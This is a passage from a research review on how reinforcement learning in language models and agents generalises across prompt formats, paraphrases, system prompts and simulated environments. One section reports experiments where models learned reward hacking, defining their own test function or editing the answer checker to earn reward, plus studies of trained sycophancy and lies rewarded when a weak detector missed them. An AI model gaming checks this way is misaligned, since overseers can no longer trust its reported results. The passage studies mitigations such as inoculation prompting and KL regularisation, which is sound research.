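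In early work, *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine known functions. The ability carried over to a second task in which the model had never practised combinations with reinforcement learning, provided it already knew that task's basic skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction did not have this effect. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend the chains of algebra problems a model solved from two parts to between three and five, but only when the earlier supervised data included some two-part chains. Without them the model made no progress, although it could solve each part.

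Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. The paper's task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 40715 becomes 07154. G adds 3 to the first digit and ignores any carry, so 07154 becomes 37154. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a solution earns a reward only if every intermediate string is correct.

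Qu taught both operations separately to three small models, which then performed each one almost perfectly. None of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem. After identical GRPO training, the two Qwen models still scored zero, while Gemma 3 1B reached 48%. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. When Qu first showed the models 100 worked examples that combined the operations, reinforcement learning raised all three scores, to between 31% and 98%.

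This suggests testing a model before training by sampling many attempts and checking whether any succeed, which requires no knowledge of how the model works inside. Such a test can mislead, because Gemma had no successes on the held-out problems even though it had some on the training problems.

Before any reinforcement learning, another of Qu's models had a skill that worked only in context. It had learned F alone and then seen 300 worked combinations, so G appeared only as part of a longer calculation. The model could sometimes use G correctly there, but it got almost no questions right when they asked for G alone. Reinforcement learning then raised its success on the combined problems to between 17% and 40%, depending on the base model. A test of G alone would have missed the skill, which is one reason Qu does not claim that testing the parts separately predicts anything beyond what the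 rate of complete solutions already does.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two skills, recalling facts from training and reading new facts in the prompt. The test questions required both skills, and some involved a relation, such as "advisor", that hadn't appeared in any training question.

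Supervised training on the combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar patterns and 18% on unseen relations, and later reinforcement learning added almost nothing. Supervised training on the two skills separately gave 35% on familiar patterns and 24% on unseen relations, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains, including on unseen relations. Models with only one of the skills did not generalise as well. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model must have the separate skills first. Their results fit that conclusion, but reinforcement learning may also have worked because the model already solved 35% of the combined questions and so had many correct answers to learn from. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

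### What the constructed models leave open

The Alice and Bob study shows that reinforcement learning in one context can destroy performance in another when the starting model ties success in the first to refusal in the second. In the study of zoo and school problems, where nobody had planted that connection, the same kind of training did no such damage, and improvement in a new context depended on what the model could already do there. Both studies simply rewarded correct solutions, so the difference in results comes mostly from the starting model.

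Neither study shows how often ordinary models resemble Alice and Bob, because researchers designed the models in both studies to fail. Barzdukas and colleagues describe theirs as existence proofs. For the same failure to arise naturally, a model would need a habit that earns reward in training, fails elsewhere and starts out more common than any habit that works in both places. Pretraining might produce such habits often or almost never.

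The exposure results have the opposite limitation. They concern models that began with almost no exposure, while an ordinary model's training data covers nearly every common setting, in amounts that outsiders usually cannot measure. If an ordinary model's performance in some setting does not improve, missing exposure may be the cause, but these experiments cannot show that it is.

These experiments also provide no general way to tell selection from forgetting. In the Alice and Bob models, the first words of an answer identify the policy, so the researchers could see that the Bob policy had disappeared while the knowledge remained. Ordinary models have no such marker. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on an online shop might have lost its skill at household tasks, or it might have kept the skill and stopped using it.

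## Experiments that change only the wording around the task

The Alice and Bob models failed under a second label because their imitation data had tied that label to refusal. In a simpler kind of experiment, researchers take an ordinary model, train it by reward on one wording of the prompt, and test it on the same tasks in another wording. The tasks require the same skills either way, so any change in the score comes from how the model handles the wording.

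### One prompt format in training, others in the test

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They trained agents on two text games, moving around a grid in BabyAI-Text and tidying a house in TWC. They wrote four prompt formats containing the same information. The first put the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines. The second reordered these parts, the third wrapped each one in tags, and the fourth presented everything as continuous prose.

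Aissi and colleagues used PPO to train three small models, with 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After training on the first format, two of them succeeded in more than 90% of housework games in that format, up from at most 45% before training. Success fell by more than 30% when the prompt switched to prose in the housework game, or to tags in the grid game. The researchers call this prompt overfitting, and larger models showed it too. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 90% on its training format and between 72% and 79% on the others.

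Despite these drops, most of what the 780-million-parameter model learned from training on the first housework format carried over to the other three. Its average over all four rose from 38% before training to 83% after. Even if it scored 100% on the trained format, it must have averaged at least 77% on the others. The same calculation for the grid game gives at least 51% on the other formats, against an average of 41% before training, so less may have carried over.

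To look for a cause, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of different prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the trained 780-million-parameter model, two different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.997, while the same situation in two formats had a similarity of 0.458, so the representations reflected format more than content. The figures before training were almost identical, at 0.998 and 0.469, so reinforcement learning did not create this pattern.

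Training on all four formats made success more even across them, but the similarity between the model's representations of the formats stayed at 0.47. A model can evidently perform well in several formats while representing them very differently, so differences in representation are a weak explanation for the drop.

Aissi and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss, an extra training term that makes the model's representations of the same situation more similar across formats and those of different situations less similar. The model still earned its rewards in the first format only. The similarity between formats rose to 0.81. On a fifth format that neither method had used in training, the 780-million-parameter model scored 86% with the contrastive loss and 80% after ordinary training on four formats. The gap was wider for the smallest model, which scored 92% and 77%. In the grid game, however,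 the 780-million-parameter model averaged slightly less with the contrastive loss than with four-format training.

Varying the prompt format during training can cause problems of its own. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with many prompt templates, and its accuracy ended up similar across them. But without a separate reward for following each template's format, training collapsed after about 1,500 steps.

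### Rewording the request

Newer agents solve far more tasks but remain sensitive to wording. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,554 paraphrases of 226 goals from ALFWorld's household tasks and changed nothing else. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. GiGPO and StraTA are recent methods for training agents over many steps.

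| Training | Original wording | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 15.3 |
| PPO | 86.0 | 49.8 |
| GRPO | 75.8 | 50.9 |
| GiGPO | 95.8 | 61.8 |
| StraTA | 92.1 | 62.5 |

When the wording was paraphrased, the trained models lost between 32% and 42% of their original success rate, and the untrained model lost 37%. Reinforcement learning therefore hardly changed the model's proportional sensitivity to wording. GiGPO raised success by 71.6 percentage points on the original wording and by 46.5 on the paraphrases, so about two thirds of the gain carried over.

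Most of the drop in the average came from paraphrases that replaced an object's name with a synonym. Adding a word, as in "hardcover book", made little difference, but replacing "book" with "novel" lowered the trained 7-billion-parameter models' success rate to below 20% in most cases. The models could still match most synonyms to the right objects. When Kim and colleagues gave them the full list of object names and asked which one a synonym referred to, they chose correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% by chance. This was about as often as before reinforcement learning.

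The models often failed to use that knowledge when the task required it. With the original word, the trained agents picked up the target at more than 90% of the steps where it was in view and not yet taken. With a synonym, the rate was 20% to 56%. The experiments with constructed models could not show whether an ordinary model had lost a skill or stopped using it, but in this case the models clearly kept the knowledge.

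This hesitation is partly reasonable, because an agent that is looking for a novel and sees a book might still find an object called a novel in an unopened drawer. Kim and colleagues therefore wrote a small program that estimates whether a better match is likely to turn up. If not, it replaces the user's word with the closest name the agent has already seen. The program raised the GiGPO model's success on paraphrases from 61.8% to 77.4% without changing the model. Many of the failures therefore came from not connecting the request to the object, since the agent could complete the task once the word was replaced.

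Reinforcement learning can also make a model sensitive to wording when it wasn't before. *PromptRL* (2026) tested image generators on original and paraphrased text descriptions. One generator, trained with a version of GRPO, scored 0.92 on a benchmark with the original descriptions and 0.81 with paraphrases. The pretrained generator had scored at least as well with paraphrases as with the originals. In *SATQuest* (2025), a small language model trained on logic problems in mathematical notation improved only slightly on similar problems told as stories or written in DIMACS, a file format for logic solvers.

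### Retelling a problem the model has already solved

Unlike the experiments above, *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with another way of teaching the same tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive programming problems, either with GRPO or by supervised imitation of reference solutions in Python. They then asked for solutions to the same problems in C++, and for solutions to versions with new stories but the same calculation and tests.

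A method that learns the original problems better will probably also do better on the variants, so the researchers compared versions of the models saved during training that scored about the same on the originals. The table compares versions that scored about 70% on the originals. All figures are percentages of attempts that passed.

| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
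|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 26 | 69 | 71 |
| Same problem in C++ | 24 | 44 | 63 |
| Same problem, new story | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| Different problem, same category | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| Unrelated problem | 22 | 20 | 34 |

Reinforcement learning kept more than four fifths of its gain when the language changed, while supervised training kept a little under half. When the story changed, reinforcement learning kept about 30% of its gain and supervised training kept none. Changing the story therefore removed most of the gain from both kinds of training, even though the answer and the way to reach it stayed the same.

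At the lowest level of recall, about 40% on the originals, however, the supervised model did better in C++ than the reinforcement learning model, at 41% against 34%. With 256 training problems instead of 64, reinforcement learning still led on the C++ and retold versions, but its advantage on different problems disappeared. A second model, based on Llama, showed the same pattern. The evidence for an advantage is therefore stronger on variants of a practised problem than on new problems.

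On the C++ test, 17.6% of the supervised model's programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% for the reinforcement learning model. The supervised model had apparently picked up habits from Python. When the researchers instead ran supervised training on correct solutions that the model had written itself, only 6.8% of programs failed to compile, and that version also held up better on the retold problems. Some of the benefit usually credited to reinforcement learning may therefore come from training on the model's own text.

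GRPO reached 60% on the original problems in 60 steps when each practice problem included the key idea as a hint, compared with 170 steps without hints. When both models had reached 60%, they did about equally well in C++ and on retold problems, but the model trained with hints did worse on different problems.

### How far a system prompt is from the default

A system prompt can change the role in which a model answers a problem without changing the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues, whose narrowness measure appears above, studied when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. Most of their evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four habits: mentioning goblins (a quirk OpenAI had found in its own models), reasoning briefly, confirming a user's answer even when it is wrong, and writing programs that pass only the visible tests.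 They taught each habit separately under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to roles such as an amnesiac or a merchant.

Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when it has no system prompt, and that this persona also influences its other roles. Training under a prompt close to the default should therefore change the shared persona and spread the habit to other roles, while training under a distant prompt should change something specific to that role.

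They measured the distance before any fine-tuning. For each system prompt, they gave the model 10,000 web texts and averaged its internal activations at the last input token. They then calculated the cosine distance between this average and the one for the default prompt, using the middle layers. Greater distance went with greater narrowness. The correlation, averaged over the four habits, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract calls this a correlation with similarity, but the analysis uses distance.)

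Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat distance as a way to rank training prompts and do not claim to predict how far a given habit will spread. Distant prompts may also differ from near ones in other relevant ways. For example, a few of the prompts ask for one of the trained habits, which could confine that habit for a reason other than distance.

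#### Changing the distance

To find where in the input a habit depended on the prompt, the researchers ran a fine-tuned model and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model. They did this either at the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the same under every prompt. Replacing activations at the system prompt removed more of the behaviour for narrow habits, while replacing them at the start-of-reply tokens removed more for broad habits. In a model that cheated under every prompt, replacing activations at the start-of-reply tokens in a single layer lowered cheating from 72% to 46%. This fits with a shared component but does not show that the component is a persona.

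A better test is to change the distance and see whether narrowness changes too. Zhao and colleagues took a distant prompt, which described a playful mentor, and trained the model under it to reproduce its own default answers to 8,000 web texts unrelated to the four habits. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the model to cheat under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1 percentage points, compared with 18.5 without the first stage. For the habit of confirming wrong answers, the first stage reduced narrowness from 26.0 points to 5.6. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and habit that they tried.

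For goblins, however, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, although the distance had shrunk by 94%. A model can therefore treat two prompts almost alike before training and still learn to separate them. In one control, training on two unrelated roles left the mentor prompt's distance almost unchanged, yet narrowness fell by 9 points for wrong answers and rose by 7.5 for cheating. Changes of that size can therefore occur with almost no change in distance. The cheating result under the mentor prompt is much larger, but several of the paper's smaller effects are not.

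Earlier training had a similar effect. When the model first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt and then learned to confirm wrong answers under other prompts, the second habit was less narrow, at 7.4 points instead of 20.7. Fine-tuning a model in several stages could therefore give a different result from applying only the final stage to the original model.

The same idea can keep a habit confined to the prompt it was trained under. Persona-preserving regularisation trains the model under one prompt and adds a KL penalty under the default prompt, which an ordinary penalty would not cover. Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen to cheat under "You are a helpful assistant". Without the added penalty, cheating learned under this prompt had spread to the others. With it, cheating under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%, while cheating under the training prompt rose slightly to 74.2%.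 Cheating was harder to confine in Llama, where the rate under other prompts was still 24.5%.

### Cheating learned by reinforcement under one system prompt

The reinforcement learning test in the same paper is much smaller, with one model, one behaviour and, for ordinary GRPO, one training prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could define the function meant to test its solution, and the solution earned full marks if that function ran without an error. Earning reward through a flaw like this is called reward hacking.

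The researchers trained the model with a prompt describing an expert Python programmer. They then tested it with that prompt, with no system prompt, with a generic assistant prompt, and with a prompt telling it not to hack. The table gives percentages, and accuracy is averaged over the four conditions.

| Training | Hacking across the four prompts | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.5 |
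| GRPO | 41.8 to 54.7 | 44.0 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0 | 40.3 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 23.3 to 45.1 | 39.1 |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 0 to 0.2 | 44.2 |

After ordinary GRPO, the model hacked 49.8% of the time under the training prompt and 53.6% under the prompt that forbade hacking. Its narrowness was −0.2, so the hacking was not confined to the training prompt. This result does not test the predicted effect of distance in reinforcement learning, which would require comparing training under near prompts with training under distant ones.

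The ordinary KL penalty and persona-preserving regularisation both stopped the hacking, but the ordinary penalty also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy, while persona-preserving regularisation kept it. However, the whole improvement was about 5 percentage points, or seven of the 150 problems, and scores varied by several points between the three runs. The table also shows only one strength of the ordinary penalty, and a weaker one might have kept more of the accuracy while still preventing the hacking.

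Surprisingly, the new method reduced cheating under the training prompt, even though its penalty applied only to answers given without a system prompt. In supervised training, the method had confined cheating to the training prompt, but in reinforcement learning it nearly eliminated it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because every supervised example contains the cheat, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must first produce the cheat by chance before reward can reinforce it. A penalty that makes the cheat rarer everywhere makes this less likely.

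### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting, the fourth row of the table, deliberately confines a behaviour to prompts that ask for it. As Anthropic describes it, developers add an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when they use the model. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting*, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the prompt told the model to speak Spanish. After training, the model still used capitals without that prompt, but it answered in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit.

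Zhao and colleagues trained a model under a prompt that described the loophole and told the model to use it. The model still hacked 23% to 45% of the time under the other prompts, with large differences between runs. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Countdown-Code*, where the model solved number puzzles in a program file and could also edit the file that checked its answer. Without any countermeasure, reinforcement learning led a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat more than 96% of the time, and the model also began to cheat on other programming tasks. When the training prompt told the model to exploit the loophole, cheating almost disappeared once that instruction was removed.

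The studies had different starting points. Khalifa and colleagues first trained their model under the ordinary prompt on 15,599 worked solutions, only about 1.2% of which involved cheating, so the model already had a well-practised honest response when reinforcement learning began. Zhao and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning. This difference is only a possible explanation, because the tasks, exploits and instructions also differed.

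In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, removing the cheating examples from the worked solutions before reinforcement learning worked better than inoculation. It kept cheating near zero and gave the highest rate of genuine solutions, about 78%. Inoculation lowered the rate of genuine solutions early in training, and the rate only partly recovered.

#### Confined or removed?

If inoculation works by tying a behaviour to a prompt, the behaviour should return with the prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested this on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters that had learned from harmful advice through supervised training, using a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. When a user typed the training instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the cases where the test was informative. Replacing the instruction with a new token that users cannot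 type reduced this to at most 8%. The paper's analysis suggests that the behaviour was still in the model but harder to reach.

The meaning of the instruction may matter less than the name "inoculation prompting" suggests. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with an arbitrary fixed prompt can also stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. The model learns to associate the trait with the prompt. This can suppress wanted traits as well as unwanted ones. Rephrasing the instruction many times during training can restore the wanted traits, but the unwanted ones tend to come back too.

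Still, an arbitrary prompt does not account for the whole effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared prompts that ask for the bad trait with placebo prompts in 6.9-billion-parameter models. The prompts asking for the trait reduced misalignment more than the placebos did, and strong ones reduced it from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Some protection remained even when the test included the prompt, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned to show the trait when prompted.

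How specific the instruction must be seems to depend on the training method. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions have worked well in reinforcement learning, while supervised training has needed precise ones. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its outputs under the instruction, so any cheat it finds is already a response to that instruction. Supervised training uses cheats the model didn't write, and these may not match how it would respond to a general instruction.

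*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculation rarely led to a genuine correction of a user's wrong answer. Confining a behaviour is sometimes not enough, because a model that stops agreeing with a wrong answer still has to give the right one.

#### Recontextualisation

Africa and Holmes describe recontextualisation as generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then training the model on them under prompts that permit it. For example, a model writes an email after an instruction to be honest. If the email earns a high reward, the update makes the model more likely to write it after an instruction to lie. This trains the model to behave well even when the prompt invites misbehaviour.

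The developers of recontextualisation tested it with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using a reward that favoured lies if a weak lie detector missed them. It reduced deception compared with standard training. They later found that changing the prompt between generating outputs and training on them shifted the outputs' probabilities so much that many fell outside GRPO's clipping range and contributed nothing to the update. Random prompts, which have the same side effect, gave similar results, so the benefit in this experiment may have come from weaker training, with little contribution from the contrast between honesty and lying.

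The developers' other experiments give better evidence that the contrast between prompts matters. In these, they selected high-scoring outputs and fine-tuned the model on them, without GRPO's clipping. Cheating decreased when the training prompt was more permissive than the prompt used to generate the outputs, and increased sharply when it was less permissive.

### Why the same change confines one behaviour and not another

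Training under a single prompt doesn't show whether the model has learned a general policy or one specific to that prompt. For example, "override the test" and "override the test when acting as a programmer" earn the same reward as long as the prompt never changes. The policy-selection theorem predicts that the starting model determines which of two such tied policies training selects. If the model already behaves very differently under the training prompt than under other prompts, the prompt-specific policy starts with an advantage. That would explain why distant personas tend to confine habits and why explicit requests sometimes do. It does not explain the goblins, which stayed confined after the distance had almost vanished.

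The effect of rewording also depends on whether it changes the part of the prompt that holds the information the behaviour needs. In Kim and colleagues' household tasks, the word "book" specified what the agent should fetch, so replacing it removed the cue the agent had learned to act on. In Zhao and colleagues' programming test, every problem ended by naming the function that would evaluate the solution, so the cue for the exploit was present under all four system prompts, including the one that forbade hacking.

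Finally, a household task needs many correct steps, and one misunderstood word can make it fail, whereas the programming exploit needs only a short function that does nothing. New wording that slightly confuses the model could therefore greatly reduce success at household tasks but barely change the hacking rate, even if both behaviours had generalised equally well.

A fairly small experiment could distinguish between the first two explanations. Researchers could repeat the programming test with system prompts close to and far from the default, and in half of the runs move the sentence naming the evaluation function from the problem into the system prompt. If the cue's position matters most, hacking should stay confined to the training prompt in those runs, even when that prompt is close to the default. If distance matters most, hacking should spread beyond training prompts that are close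 to the default wherever the sentence appears, provided the model can still tell which function to replace.

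## Training in one environment or subject and testing in others

Developers often want agents to handle new tasks as well as reworded prompts for the same task. For example, an agent trained in an online shop may next have to do household chores, which involve different goals, observations and commands. Two studies from early 2026 trained agents in one simulated environment at a time and tested them in several others. One found small average gains in the untrained environments, and the other found mostly losses.

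### Five environments, with small average gains

The section on measurement gives Xi and colleagues' averages for a 3-billion-parameter model. They ran the same experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each turn, the agent writes its reasoning and an action, and the environment responds. Besides WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, the environments are SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, and TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100.

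| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Mean change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

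For both model sizes, training raised the score in the training environment by 15 to 79 points. In environments the models weren't trained in, scores rose by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, and 15 of the larger model's 20 scores went up.

BabyAI accounts for about 60% of that 3.4-point average gain. The four models trained in other environments gained an average of 10.6 points on BabyAI, compared with about 1.7 points across the other four test environments. SearchQA scores barely changed, and ALFWorld scores fell slightly. Xi and colleagues suggest that TextCraft and BabyAI need less background knowledge, while ALFWorld and SearchQA require actions in a strict form and give little feedback. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command.

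The BabyAI and WebShop scores also seem to include partial credit. Both environments give graded rewards, and many of the reported scores don't correspond to a whole number of successes. A 10-point gain in either could therefore mean that the agent finished more tasks or that it got further on tasks it still failed.

The clearest case of useful transfer is from SearchQA to WebShop, where training on SearchQA raised the score from 28.6 to 47.1. In the researchers' example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products, while the model trained on SearchQA wrote a more selective query and picked the right item. The two tasks share a step, and the theory of planning predicts transfer in such cases. But training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points.

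### The action list in BabyAI

The largest loss was also in WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, while WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues think the score fell because the agent came to depend on the list and could no longer produce valid actions without one.

This explanation is plausible, because an agent that can choose from a list of actions gets no practice at working out which commands are possible. But several of the same study's results fit it poorly. The smaller model improved in WebShop after BabyAI training, and the larger model improved a little in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which also have no action list.

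When the larger model trained in WebShop and then in BabyAI, its WebShop score barely changed, going from 86.50 to 86.38. BabyAI training therefore doesn't leave a model generally unable to act without a list. It harmed the model's shopping only when that skill was still weak. The researchers base their explanation on reading the agents' transcripts. A more direct test would be to train in BabyAI without the list and see whether the WebShop score still falls.

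### From easy tasks to hard ones

Transfer was much stronger within an environment. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them, then trained on one group and tested on both. The table shows that model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
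|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks alone gave 94% of the available gain in WebShop and 64% in SearchQA, with the other three environments in between. Much of what the model learned must therefore have been about the environment, such as which commands work and how to read the replies, rather than about particular tasks. That would also explain why so little of it carried over to environments with different commands and replies.

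The researchers recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so it is a reasonable default but does not reliably improve results.

### One environment after another, or all together

A developer who knows which environments matter can train in all of them. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by 2 points on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

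They conclude that a model trained in one environment and then another generally scores at least as high in the second as a model trained only there, but their figures are a little less favourable. The score was at least as high in only 5 of the 20 pairs, and on average it was 2.3 points lower. In the worst case, a model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model trained only there.

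They also trained one model through all five environments in sequence and compared it with a model trained on a random mixture of all five. The results were similar, although there was more forgetting on ALFWorld and SearchQA during the long sequences. They tested only a few of the possible orders.

Training an agent in a mix of environments improves its performance in those environments, but that improvement is little evidence of how it will perform in others. The order of training can also affect performance in a new environment. In TextCraft, which neither group had trained in, models trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher than models trained in the reverse order.

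### Four environments, with mostly losses

In the study that included the WebShop run from the background section, Liu and colleagues also trained their Llama model in ALFWorld, Sokoban, and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). They started from two versions of the model. The first was the one described earlier, which had already had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. Because it almost never succeeded in SciWorld, they made a second version by supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with transcripts that the first had generated in ALFWorld and WebShop.

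The table gives success rates in per cent. The researchers did not test models from the first starting point in SciWorld after training, because these models still almost never succeeded there.

| Starting point | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing further | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| First | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | |
| First | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | |
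| First | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | |
| Second | Nothing further | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Second | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Second | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Second | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Second | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Of the 18 scores in untrained environments, 16 fell and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less. The average change was −9.5 points from the first starting point and −4.4 from the second. Each figure is an average over three runs and four saved versions of the model, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the pattern.

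#### Long observations and long plans

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environment that are associated with smaller losses, and found that realism was not one of them. Models trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did better in SciWorld than models trained in ALFWorld, although ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar handling of objects.

They settled on two properties. State information richness is how much the agent has to read, measured as the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is how hard it is to make a long plan, measured as the average number of steps in an attempt, counting each failure as 50 steps. From the second starting point, training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which are fairly high on both measures, did the least harm to other abilities. Training on ALFWorld, which has 1,572 characters per state against 2,851 to 3,114 for the others,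 did the most harm.

Four environments are too few to establish this, and the researchers call the evidence indicative. Attempts in ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban lasted an average of 42.0, 43.5 and 44.0 steps, which are close together. Each failure counts as 50 steps, so the averages also depend heavily on how often the model fails. ALFWorld also tied with Sokoban as the best training environment on the researchers' own ranking when training began from the first starting point.

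ALFWorld training might also have done more harm because the model learned more from it. To check, the researchers trained on Sokoban for twice as long, which brought the gain to 68.4 points, above the 60.6 from ALFWorld. The Sokoban model still did better than the ALFWorld model in WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%), but it no longer did better in SciWorld (9.7% against 10.0%).

#### Adding irrelevant detail

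A better test changes one property and keeps the task the same. Liu and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into the observations in about half of the training attempts. They added sentences about objects such as a greasy spoon to the household tasks, advertisements to the shop, and objects that the player could not reach to Sokoban.

This raised 11 of 15 scores in untrained environments and lowered 3. The average loss fell from 6.8 points to 4.0, while performance in the training environment stayed about the same. These averages use the paper's success rates because its percentages for the first starting point do not match them.

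The researchers regard this as causal evidence for the effect of state richness. It is good evidence that the added text helps, but that text was irrelevant to the task, so the agent may have benefited from practice at ignoring distractions. If so, an environment with long, relevant observations would not have the same effect.

#### Supervised warm-up

The two starting points also show how earlier training affects later losses. After training in ALFWorld, success in WebShop fell by 19.2 points with the first starting point but by only 7.8 with the second, whose supervised data included WebShop. The pattern reversed in Sokoban, which was not in that data. ALFWorld training raised the Sokoban score by 1.5 points with the first starting point and lowered it by 4.3 with the second.

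Liu and colleagues conclude that supervised warm-up protects performance in the environments it covers and makes performance in others more vulnerable. The transcripts from WebShop and ALFWorld included failed attempts, so exposure to an environment may protect an ability even without correct examples. This resembles the result for models trained first in WebShop and then in BabyAI. The evidence that performance in other environments becomes more vulnerable is weaker because it comes mainly from changes of a few points in Sokoban.

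#### Reasoning before acting

In another comparison, the agents acted without writing any reasoning first. From the second starting point, a model trained this way in ALFWorld succeeded in WebShop 1.0% of the time, compared with 30.5% for one that reasoned. Most other scores in untrained environments were lower too, though Sokoban scores sometimes rose. In the training environment, agents that skipped reasoning did as well or better in several cases. For example, training in Sokoban from the second starting point raised the Sokoban score by 60.7 points without reasoning and 35.7 points with it.

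Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent trained without written reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. They may be right, but they removed reasoning from both training and testing, and they don't report how a model without written reasoning scored before training. Some of the gap could therefore have existed already.

### Why one study found gains and the other losses

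The choice of environments can't fully explain why the studies' results conflict, because they conflict even in the two environments the studies share. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Trained in → tested in | Xi and colleagues, 3B | Xi and colleagues, 7B | Liu and colleagues, first start | Liu and colleagues, second start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop → ALFWorld | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
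| ALFWorld → WebShop | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |

The starting checkpoint probably accounts for part of the difference. Xi and colleagues started from the released Qwen models. Liu and colleagues' first starting model had just been trained in WebShop, and two thirds of its net loss was in WebShop. The original Llama model almost never succeeded there, so even the 15.2% success rate left after ALFWorld training was higher than Llama's. Later training seems to have undone much of a skill the model had only recently learned. But this doesn't explain the fall in ALFWorld, which the first starting model had not been trained in.

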